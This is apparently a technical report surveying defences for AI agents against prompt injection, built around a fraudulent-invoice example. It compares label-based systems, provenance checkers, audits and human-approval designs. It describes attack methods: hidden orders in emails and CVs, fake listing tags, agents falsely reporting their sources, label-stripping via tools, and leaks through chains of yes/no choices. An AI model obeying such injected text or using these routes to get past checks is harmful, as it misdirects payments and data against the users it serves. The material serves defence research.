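| Basic, o1 | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | – |
| FIDES, o1 | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | – |

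Label creep shows in the basic agent's Slack score, which fell from 93% to 20% when the checks were turned on. Hiding untrusted text recovered part of that loss. With the o1 reasoning model, FIDES averaged about 61% across the four settings with checks on, compared with 44% for the basic agent with checks and 84% without them. The protection therefore still lowered the average by about 23 percentage points. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and o1 handled the variables much better, so a current model would probably lose less.

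Many of the remaining failures were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behavior an attacker would exploit.

The zeros need more caution. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gives the agent perfect knowledge of where the attacks will come from, which no company has. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often the labels would be right.

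The counts also depend on a manual review. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was real. Some AgentDojo tests count an attack as successful once the agent requests a tool, even if the policy then blocks the call. Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks that only changed the text shown to the user, such as one that made the agent enthusiastically praise a particular hotel. FIDES does not claim to stop these, but a user who booked the hotel because of that praise might still consider it an attack.

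The last reason matters most for the invoice. In this test, the policy for sending money checked the label on the decision to pay but ignored the labels on the arguments. The check would therefore have allowed an agent to store account 4417 from the email in a variable, without reading it, and pass it to the payment tool. FIDES can check each argument separately, and a company that pays suppliers needs to use that feature.

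Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion on AgentDojo at up to 30% for both CaMeL and FIDES. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) later used the benchmark to compare CaMeL with its own design, ELBA, and every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policy checks switched off. Newer models have apparently learned to ignore attacks of this kind, so a perfect score no longer distinguishes a protected agent from an unprotected one. The same paper notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, so a perfect score doesn't mean the models are safe either.

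### Following only the inputs that mattered

FIDES and CaMeL prevent label creep by controlling what the planning model reads. Another approach is to let the model read more and then try to work out which inputs affected its output. If the agent has read ten emails and a supplier record, but only the record influenced the account number, the number could keep the label T.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, called permissive label propagation. Their method looks for a smaller part of the context that produces a similar answer, generates the answer again from that part alone and gives the new answer that part's label. The better label is justified because the model doesn't see the omitted text the second time. However, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *RTBAS* that even the faster version of the search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with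 four to six levels.

Before the agent produces its next message, RTBAS uses a screener to select, in one step, the parts of the history that seem relevant. The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. RTBAS joins the labels of the selected parts into one label and masks any part of the history whose label is more restrictive. The agent then writes its tool call from the unmasked history. RTBAS runs the call if its label satisfies the policy, and otherwise asks the user whether to run it.

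Because of the masking, a mistake by the screener should not let an attack through unnoticed. If the screener wrongly leaves out a hostile email, the agent doesn't see it. If the screener wrongly includes one, the label becomes U and the user gets a question. A mistake can therefore lead to an unnecessary question or make a task fail for lack of information.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policy, across 629 pairings of task and attack. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. The 7.4% figure may slightly understate the loss, because Zhong and colleagues trained that screener on 40 cases from AgentDojo. Average time per task in the bank setting roughly doubled, from 4.4 seconds to about 9.

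In this test, Zhong and colleagues skipped every call that RTBAS would have asked the user about, rather than simulating the user's answers, so the test doesn't show how often a user would have had to answer. They examined this in a smaller test of their own, with 37 tasks involving private data. Asking about every call led to needless questions in 30% of cases. The language-model screener reduced this to 8%, but in another 11% of cases it failed to ask when it should have.

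RTBAS would not help much with the invoice. It checks a single label for the whole call against the policy, and the amount comes from the email, so it would prompt the clerk about every payment, whether it was going to 0962 or 4417. Better tracking avoids marking a call as dependent on untrusted text when it isn't, but a payment that does depend on an email needs a separate check on each argument.

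### Measuring influence in bits

A screener gives a yes or no for each part of the history. *GIF* (geometric information flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much each part affected the output. A language model turns every word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF considers how the model's next word would change if the embeddings for one passage shifted slightly at random. If the next word would hardly change, the passage had little influence.

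The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the random shift S and the next word Y, written I(S; Y), which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Calculating it exactly would take too long for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation:

```
GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)
I(S; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)     as τ → 0
```

The matrix M measures how strongly a shift in each direction changes the probabilities of the next word. I in the top line is the identity matrix, τ is the size of the shifts, and o(τ) is an error term that shrinks faster than τ. In an example about a hiring agent, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

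Štorek and colleagues have a machine-checked proof of the inequality and call the measure "locally sound". "Locally" means that the proof covers only tiny shifts in the embedding of the text that the model actually read, and it assumes that the model behaves smoothly there. An attacker would write a different email, and the proof does not cover how much that could change the payment. The case for GIF therefore depends on experiments.

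The test results are fairly encouraging. Štorek and colleagues tested whether GIF ranks the attacker's words higher in runs where an attack succeeds than in runs where it fails. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On AgentDojo, when the test used the top 50 words, GIF averaged 0.91 across six open models and the team's reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method averaged 0.84. With only the top five words, the scores were 0.75 and 0.56. The test required knowing in advance which words were the attacker's.

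A real system doesn't know that, so in a second test GIF picked out the most influential untrusted passages and another language model decided whether to allow the action. This worked about as well as giving that model the entire run, or better, and on two of the three benchmarks it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens when GIF picked only one passage. But it gives up the main advantage of labels, a structural check, because the final decision again depends on a model that reads the attacker's text and judges its content.

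### Asking a person when the labels don't settle it

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that most comparisons make label checks look worse than they are. In these comparisons, a protected agent fails a task if the check blocks it even once, while an unprotected agent can make any call, as if a person approved everything. In practice, many coding agents already stop for approval before each consequential action, so the group suggests counting how many of those approvals the labels make unnecessary.

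Two measures track how much approval an agent needs. The first is the total number of calls that fail the check in tasks the agent completes, since each such call would need an approval. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with none. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking cut the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

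PRUDENTIA, an agent that builds on FIDES, tells its planning model about the labels and the policy so that the model can plan around them. The model must also explain why it wants to open a hidden variable before it does so. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.9.

Part of the gain comes from PRUDENTIA being able to ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label from U to T. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

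For the invoice, endorsing the whole email would be a mistake. The clerk would see a plausible email from a regular supplier and endorse it, and account 4417 would then count as trusted. Endorsing an email vouches for everything in it, including any line the clerk overlooked. It seems safer to endorse single values, such as an account number the clerk has confirmed by phone. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on harmless tasks and assumed the user would grant them, so their figures measure how many questions an agent asks but not how well people answer.

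### What the guarantee assumes

With the right policy, label checks can guarantee that no untrusted value reaches a protected argument, but the guarantee depends on several conditions.

- The labels must be right. A system that labels every supplier record T will pay the fraudster if somebody has already entered 4417 there. In one of RTBAS's test cases, text that the user had written contained the attack, and the label T let it pass.
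- The policy must cover the argument that matters, as the payment policy in the FIDES test did not.
- The tools must preserve labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that sends private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. By sending a message to itself and reading it back, the agent would strip off the private label. A supplier record that the agent can edit creates the same problem for integrity.
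- The user, the planning model, the system prompt and the tools' own code must not be working for the attacker. FIDES and PRUDENTIA both take this for granted.
- Every consequential call must pass through the check, or the agent can simply take another route.

Even when all of these hold, the formal guarantee for FIDES covers only part of what an observer could learn. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which concerns data that the agent copies or transforms on its way to an output. If two databases differ only in their secret contents, the same sequence of tool calls must produce the same public results on both. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of sequence, which may depend on the secret contents. For example, if an agent pays suppliers early only when the company's cash balance is high, the timing reveals something about the balance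 to every supplier, even though the agent never sends the figure.

Costa and colleagues accept this because the stricter alternative would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. They regard what leaks this way as limited. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) counters that the guarantee is weakest where data can act as instructions, and that attackers can make leaks through an agent's choices efficient. An attacker who can get the agent to make one yes-or-no choice after another can learn an eight-digit account number in about 27 choices.

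The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent makes sensible decisions. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount and changed the password without opening the transaction's description. The check allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

### Products that use these labels

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have added information-flow labels to some products, though developers have to switch most of these features on. The features build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, which has spare fields that can carry labels.

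GitHub's MCP server can label the files and issues it returns, marking those from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This addresses a known attack in which a stranger uses an issue in a public repository to request information from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is labelled untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting anything in public. Treating everything in a private repository as trusted is a rough approximation, since employees paste in text from elsewhere.

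GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that tracks these labels and enforces policies. The setting covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and doesn't yet support other servers. Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a security module that hides untrusted results in variables, provides a quarantined model, and can either block a call that breaks the policy or ask a person about it.

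Neither product has built-in information about supplier records. Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that adds labels for tools whose makers supply none. To use it, the company would have to describe the output of each of its three tools, write a short function that works out the labels on that output, and write or choose a policy for each tool. The code would be short, and most of the effort would probably go into deciding which fields of an email and of a supplier record should be labelled T.

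## Judging an action by the pattern of its sources

Fixed label rules require someone to label each source and write a policy for each tool. Another approach is to record many legitimate runs of the same agent, let software learn where the arguments in its tool calls usually come from, and block calls that depart from the pattern. This suits an agent with a narrow job. The invoice agent routinely looks up the supplier and pays the account on file, so a payment to an account number taken from an email would stand out.

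In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) built a system that works this way. A classifier compares each call with the patterns in earlier runs. An allowlist clears some of the calls the classifier can't settle, and a language model judges the rest against the user's request.

### The notation for an argument

Agent-Sentry records a run as the user's prompt, u, followed by the tool calls c1, c2 and so on. Each argument of a call has four parts:

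```
(a, v, s, d) = (name, value, source set, derivation type)
```

The source set lists the earlier calls that supplied the value, and it can include u. The derivation type is "verbatim" if the agent copied the value, "derived" if it worked the value out from a source, and "generated" if it made the value up itself. In the invoice run, c1 is `read_email`, c2 is `get_supplier_record` and c3 is the payment:

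```
c3 = send_payment
  (payee,    supplier's name,  {c1, c2},  verbatim)
  (amount,   $48,200,          {c1},      verbatim)
  (account,  ending 4417,      {c1},      verbatim)
```

The source sets link the calls into a provenance graph, in which a link named "account" runs from `read_email` to `send_payment`. The developer sorts the tools into those that only read data and those that act, and marks the reading tools that return text outsiders may have written. Agent-Sentry checks only calls to the tools that act.

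### The classifier, the allowlist and the judge

The classifier may search an email for a matching account number, but it doesn't interpret the wording, so persuasive text has no direct effect on it. Sequeira and Iqbal built two versions.

One version computes 17 numbers for each call, such as how many sensitive arguments came from untrusted tools and what fraction of the arguments came from the user's prompt. It then uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise returns "ambiguous".

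The other version uses 11 hand-written detectors. Eight flag anomalies, such as an argument from a tool that never supplied it in a legitimate run. Three check for signs that a call is legitimate, such as every sensitive value appearing in the user's prompt. Any single detector misfires too often, so software searches labelled runs for combinations that occurred only in attacks, only in legitimate calls, or in both. The system blocks a call that matches a combination seen only in attacks and treats it as ambiguous if the combination occurred in both. It allows a call that matches no known combination, which is risky for payments because a new kind of attack may not match any.

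For an ambiguous call, Agent-Sentry checks an allowlist of values from legitimate runs, such as account 0962 for `send_payment`. A listed value passes only if it comes from a trusted source in the current run. In one test setting, lily.white@gmail.com is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. Agent-Sentry can accept the address when it comes from the user and flag it when it comes from an email, whereas a plain allowlist must either always accept it or always refuse it. The allowlist omits amounts and message text because they change with every call, so it would not detect a payment of $84,200 instead of $48,200.

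Calls that remain ambiguous go to the judge, a language model that receives the user's prompt, the proposed call, the reported sources and short excerpts of the untrusted text. It is instructed to block a value that came from a passage giving the AI orders, and to allow one that came from ordinary content serving the user's request. If a user says "pay the bill from bills.txt", the judge can therefore allow an account number that nobody has used before.

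For the payment to 4417, the classifier would return "block" or "ambiguous", depending on the runs it had learned from. The allowlist could not approve a new account number that came from an email. If the email contained a hidden order to pay the new account, the judge would probably block the payment. If it only said that the supplier had changed banks, the judge would have no order to find and might well allow the payment. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the judge cannot reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real but carries the attacker's account number. The fixed rule would hold the payment whether or not the email contained a hidden order.

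### Sources that the agent reports itself

Agent-Sentry gets the source set and derivation type from the agent. It adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool's arguments, then strips those fields out before the tool runs. In the provenance record, these would be declared links, so a hidden line in the email could lead the agent to report this:

```
(account,  ending 4417,  {c2},  verbatim)
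```

Sequeira and Iqbal added several cross-checks. Software searches the supplier record for 4417, doesn't find it, and then finds it in the email. The XGBoost version also counts the values that appear in earlier untrusted text, whatever source the agent reported. A source that doesn't exist is classed as unknown, not trusted. The judge can also see text that the agent read but did not cite.

These checks depend mostly on exact matches, so they have the usual weaknesses of matching. In the rule version, the detector for falsely cited trusted sources works only if the agent reports the value as copied, so it would miss a value falsely reported as "derived". Another detector compares the reported derivation type with earlier runs and might still catch the false report.

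Sequeira and Iqbal concede that their checks only reduce reliance on the agent's own account of its sources. They suggest training models to report sources better or running a separate model to track the sources. For payments, a safer option is to have the gateway copy the account number directly from the supplier record.

### What Agent-Sentry's tests measured

Existing benchmarks have few tasks, and most of their prompts omit all sensitive details, which the agent must find in a file or message. Sequeira and Iqbal therefore had a model generate 757 tasks for seven agents, along with 3,734 rewordings. They ran these with and without attacks, which produced 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 runs in which the attack succeeded. They also collected 126 legitimate runs and 544 successful attacks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life.

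Each pair in the table gives the percentage of legitimate runs allowed, then the percentage of successful attacks blocked. "Held-out" results come from tests on runs that were not used to fit the system.

| Test | XGBoost version | Rule version |
|---|---|---|
| Large dataset, held-out runs | 96.4 / 96.8 | 89.3 / 95.3 |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, fitted only on the large dataset | 64.4 / 90.9 | 79.1 / 95.0 |
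| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-out runs | 69.1 / 91.2 | 87.1 / 93.2 |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same runs for fitting and testing | – | 95.1 / 94.3 |

The bottom row gives the headline result of 94.3% of successful injections blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. The paper's introduction and an appendix put the second figure at 95.4%, but the abstract and the main comparison table both give 95.1%. With 126 legitimate runs, the difference is less than one run.

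More seriously, Sequeira and Iqbal fitted the rules to the same runs they tested them on. They argue that this makes the comparison with hand-written policies fair, since the people who write those policies also know the whole benchmark. The held-out figures still seem a better guide, because a company can't fit its checks to future attacks. On the held-out runs, the rule version stopped about one in eight legitimate runs. Attacks are also far rarer in most companies than in this dataset, so most of the runs it stopped there would be legitimate.

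The comparison with other systems also looks less favourable to Agent-Sentry on held-out runs. Progent, which enforces hand-written limits on tools and argument values, allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs on the two benchmarks and blocked 88.4% of attacks. Agent-Sentry's rule version blocked more attacks than Progent but also stopped about twice as many legitimate runs. On the large dataset, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs. CaMeL, which writes its whole plan first, blocked 99.3% of attacks on the two benchmarks but completed 31.0% of the legitimate tasks and none of those from AgentDyn. It took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for Progent and 4.3 to 5.5 for Agent-Sentry.

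Sequeira and Iqbal also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On the large dataset, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, so the other two layers added little accuracy. They did greatly reduce how often the system used the judge. The XGBoost version sent the judge 3.1% of actions, and the rule version sent it 31%. The XGBoost version also cut the average checking time per run from 2.4 seconds to about 0.07 seconds and gave attackers fewer chances to influence the judge.

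The judge's score depended heavily on its prompt. With a basic prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks. Among the runs they could settle without the judge, XGBoost and the allowlist allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.3% of attacks.

None of these attacks was designed to defeat Agent-Sentry. Sequeira and Iqbal tried three wordings of the injected instructions, and Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of the attacks with each wording, which suggests that the wording matters little. They did not test an attacker who knew the rules and tried to make the agent misreport its sources.

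### PIPES: checking that a source stays within its role

The judge in Agent-Sentry looks for instructions, but an attack doesn't need to contain any. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles has 3.9. Restaurants write the tags on their own listings, so the attacker adds a tag claiming that the platform now rates Attacker Noodles 4.9. The agent orders from Attacker Noodles, and a model reviewing the order does not flag it because it appears to match the request.

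The restaurant may use tags to describe its noodles, but it has no authority to set the platform's ratings. PIPES enforces this distinction before the agent reads a tool's response. It splits the response into units, which can be single fields or whole emails, and a language model checks each unit in two ways:

- Does the unit contain the kind of information expected there?
- Does it contradict a more trusted source?

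A unit fails only if it breaks one of these conditions, so text from an outsider can pass. For structured data, the tool's developer writes down in advance what each field should contain. Ordinary software checks numbers and fixed choices, and the model then uses them as trusted reference points. What an email or web page should contain depends on why the agent opened it. If the agent opened an inbox to find a GitHub login code, the expected content is a code from GitHub, and PIPES flags a code from any other sender.

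Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES with 195 attacks across six sets of tasks. For each attack, a language model wrote the malicious text and had up to ten attempts to improve it. After each failure, it could see the agent's reasoning and the verdicts from PIPES. PIPES cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% when the agent ran on Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents did slightly better on legitimate tasks with PIPES, but the differences are small enough to be chance. In the delivery, in-store and travel sets, a model that reviewed only the Gemma agent's proposed actions still let through 29% to 50% of attacks.

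This is a harder test than Agent-Sentry faced, because the attacker could adapt to the defence. But for those same three sets, Kariyappa and colleagues discarded any attack goal that an ordinary, permitted value in the field could achieve. They therefore left out the attacks PIPES is least able to stop. They acknowledge that a false value can pass if it fits its expected role, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted.

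For the invoice, the outcome depends on what the company expects a supplier's email to contain. If emails may announce new bank details, the claim about 4417 is allowed. If they may give only amounts and due dates, PIPES should flag the claim, even if it is true. PIPES could not have detected the conflict with 0962 when the email arrived, because the agent had not yet opened the supplier record. A false amount would probably pass under either policy.

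In the tests, PIPES deleted every unit it flagged. Here, that would remove the whole email, including the invoice, so the company would do better to hold the email for the clerk, which PIPES allows.

### Showing the model where text came from

A simpler approach is to leave outside text in the prompt, add a note about its source and rely on the model to give it less weight. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 450 tasks.

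In one experiment, each model received the evidence for the correct action and a claim pointing to a different tool or argument value. The claim was labelled either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external, with everything else kept the same. The prompt also stated which sources the model could rely on. Across five open models, the error rate was 6.7% without the claim, 12.2% when the claim was labelled trusted, and 9.5% when it was labelled untrusted. The claim therefore added about half as many errors with the untrusted label as with the trusted one.

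The written policy also reduced errors caused by untrusted claims, from 14.9% of cases to 9.5%. Most of the gain came from a few models. For Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the policy cut the rate from 20.8% to 2.7%, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite erred in about 28% of cases with or without it.

Models can also fall back on an unauthorised source when the proper one is missing. In one task, a user authorised two bags on a flight, but an outdated preference in the prompt listed four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it returned to two. This pattern of right, wrong and right again appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if `get_supplier_record` failed and the only account number left in the prompt was 4417.

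The models were fairly small or old, and Liao and colleagues wrote the tasks to mix authorised and unauthorised information, so these figures don't measure error rates for agents in use. Current models may do better. A source label in the prompt seems worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but the gateway still has to check the call.

### NeuroTaint: reconstructing influence after the run

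External content can influence an agent's action without supplying any suspicious value for a gateway to find. An email might say that company policy now requires early payment, and the agent might then pay five other suppliers ahead of time. The email would have caused these payments, even though every account number came from the supplier record and every amount from a genuine invoice.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) built NeuroTaint to find such influence in the log after a run. They call a case like this one implicit control influence, because the source changes the agent's decision even though the source's content doesn't appear in the call. NeuroTaint also looks for content the agent has copied or paraphrased, and for either kind of influence passing through memory into a later session.

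For each consequential call, it works through these tests until one succeeds:

1. During the run, it adds a random code to each tool result. If the code turns up in a later call, the agent copied text from that result.
2. It measures how much text the source and the call share.
3. It compares their meanings using embeddings, first for the whole source and then for short sections of it.
4. It gives a language model two versions of the agent's history, one real and one with neutral text in place of the source. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call.

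The last test takes less computation than replaying the run many times, but it produces a model's prediction of the agent's behaviour rather than an observation of it. NeuroTaint follows influence through memory by storing the source label with each saved note and restoring the label when the agent retrieves the note. It could therefore connect a payment to an email that the agent summarised a month earlier.

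Cai and colleagues created a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of which involve genuine influence from untrusted data. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 genuine cases and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, Microsoft's label-based system, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage, because Microsoft designed it to block a call whenever untrusted data could have affected the call, whether or not it did, and because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. On two older benchmarks, which measure unsafe actions instead, the systems scored almost the same.

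The gap was largest for influence between sessions or between agents, where NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 cases and FIDES found five. A label that lasts only for one session can't help with a note the agent reads a month later.

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where a call resembled a source that had not influenced it, but in only two of the other 186 scenarios without genuine influence. A supplier's monthly invoices look much alike, so an audit could easily attribute this month's payment to last month's email. NeuroTaint also missed 13 cases of genuine influence, seven of which involved repeated rewording.

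Cai and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.6 which of the 203 flagged cases involved an unsafe action. It dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight of the genuine cases. NeuroTaint itself added about 0.25 seconds per execution, which didn't delay the agent because the audit ran afterwards.

### Choosing between these checks and fixed rules

| | Fixed labels | Agent-Sentry | PIPES | NeuroTaint |
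|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Label each source and write a policy for each tool | Sort the tools, list the sensitive arguments and label hundreds of runs | Describe what each field or tool should return | List the tools that read outside text and those that act |
| Unfamiliar but legitimate action | Blocks it if it breaks the policy | May ask a model to judge it | Doesn't check actions; passes content that fits its role | Doesn't block anything |
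| Added cost | Extra model calls to read hidden text | A 1.2-second model call for 3% to 31% of actions | A model call for each response it screens | About 0.25 seconds per execution, afterwards |
| Assurance | Keeps untrusted values out of protected arguments if the labels and policy are right | Test results only | Test results only | Test results only, after the action |

Learning from past runs still takes manual work, although Sequeira and Iqbal present the lack of hand-written policies as an advantage. Somebody has to sort the tools, name the sensitive arguments (21 in their tests) and collect the runs. Their large dataset had between 237 and 681 legitimate runs for each agent, plus at least 93 successful attacks. A company with a new invoice agent would have few runs and perhaps no attacks, so it would have to stage some. It would also have to make sure that the runs it labelled legitimate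 really were, because if the agent had already paid several fraudsters using account numbers from emails, the software would learn to treat such payments as normal.

For `send_payment`, the company can write the important rule in one line. Learning it from hundreds of examples would take more work and give a weaker result. A learned check is better suited to an office assistant that emails hundreds of people for many different reasons, because it would be hard to write down every acceptable combination of recipient and source.

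A company can use both the account rule and Agent-Sentry, but the gateway should apply the account rule first and refuse any payment that breaks it, even one the judge would allow. Otherwise, a persuasive email could still get a payment through, because Agent-Sentry runs any call that its judge allows.

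## Deciding which actions need approval, and by whom

A payment that fails the account rule stays on hold until somebody decides what to do with it. Other payments pass the rule but are too large to leave to an agent. An approval structure specifies in advance which actions need approval, who may give it, how many people must agree and what their approval covers.

### Sorting actions into forbid, allow and ask

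In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a common arrangement they call an approval gate. The gateway first applies deny rules, which block an action unconditionally. It then applies allow rules, which let low-risk actions run, and sends any remaining actions to a person for approval. Deny rules come first so that a rule allowing payments under $500 cannot let through a small payment to a blocked account.

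Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if wrong. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses the same two tests. It also has a "notify" tier for medium-risk actions, which run without approval while an operator is kept informed.

An agent that acts on external content needs another test, which is who supplied the arguments. A $900 payment to the account in the supplier record and a $900 payment to an account in an email are the same size and equally hard to reverse, but a stranger may have chosen where the second one goes. A company could set up its approval structure like this:

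1. List every tool call that changes something outside the agent, with the most money or the most records that one call can affect.
2. Note whether the company can undo each one, how long that would take and what it would lose anyway. A deleted file may be in a backup, but nobody can take back a password that the agent has emailed to a stranger.
3. Mark the arguments that decide who benefits or what changes, and list the acceptable sources for each.
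4. Write the deny rules and then the allow rules. Everything else goes to an approver, including calls to tools that nobody has classified.
5. For those calls, decide who may approve, how many people must, and what happens if nobody answers. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which for a payment means not paying.
6. Estimate how many reviews this creates each week, and change the rules if the approvers could not do them properly.

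For the invoice agent, the result might be:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Source of the key arguments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email or a supplier record | Nothing to undo | – | Allow |
| Pay up to $10,000 | Rarely, once the money has left | Account from the supplier record; amount matches a purchase order | Allow and notify the clerk |
| Pay up to $10,000 | Rarely | Account from the supplier record; amount only in the email | One approver |
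| Pay more than $10,000 | Rarely | Account from the supplier record | Two approvers |
| Pay any amount | Rarely | Account not in the supplier record | Hold until a person confirms the account and updates the record |
| Change the supplier record, the payment rules or the log | Only if somebody notices | Any | Forbid |

The agent has no tool for the last row at present, but the rule will already be there if a developer adds one.

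### What people do with approval prompts

It is tempting to send every doubtful action to a person. The evidence suggests that people stop reading the requests quite quickly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the actions had been auto-approved, typically because the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script. The reports illustrate how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people rarely report prompts that worked.

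Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and that about 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

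A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

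Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. A finance manager releasing the company's money would probably do better. A decline over a session would still be expected from fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit rather than trust, so a gateway shouldn't turn ten approvals for one supplier into a standing permission.

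Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 deployed agents as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while running. The prompt is often a raw command or a bare question. More informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, usually come with less common forms of approval. Many products reduce the number of prompts with an "always allow" button, but each click permanently expands the agent's permissions, and few products make it easy to narrow them again.

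In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often faced a similar choice between frequent prompts and a model that reviewed actions with little transparency or user control.

### Approving an action, a batch or a plan

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that agents that ask for approval too often teach people to click "allow" by reflex. It compares this to an attack in which a criminal sends someone login requests until they accept one. When people approve without thinking, a record of approval is poor evidence that they agreed to the action.

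As an alternative, NIST briefly mentions "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent starts. It says that model providers are working on them and that standards for them may not exist yet, so each company has to decide what a plan should contain and when to use one.

Approving each action individually lets the approver see the real arguments. A manager looking at a single request can compare the account with the one on file and ask why the amount is higher than last month's. This works for a few large payments, but with hundreds of small ones the manager will start to skim.

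Batch approval interrupts people less and lets them compare items, so two invoices with the same number stand out. But it only works for actions that can wait, and an approver may miss one bad item among 40 good ones. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them all at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users were interrupted less. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review.

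The invoice agent could similarly add payments to a queue that the company releases every Thursday. Before the release, correcting a mistake only means deleting an entry. Batch review doesn't suit actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret, so YoloFS asks for approval before it allows access to sensitive files.

Plan approval comes before the work starts, when the approver may be paying more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from users who simply want the job done differently. The drawback is that nobody yet knows what the agent will find in the emails, so the plan has to set limits that software can check. For the invoices, it could say:

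- Pay invoices due by 9 October.
- Use only accounts from the supplier record.
- Pay only amounts that match a purchase order.
- Pay at most $10,000 per invoice and $700,000 in total.
- Stop at 18:00 on Friday.

The gateway can check every payment against these limits and send exceptions to a person. It could not do this with a plan to "process this week's invoices carefully", because that plan sets no limits it can check.

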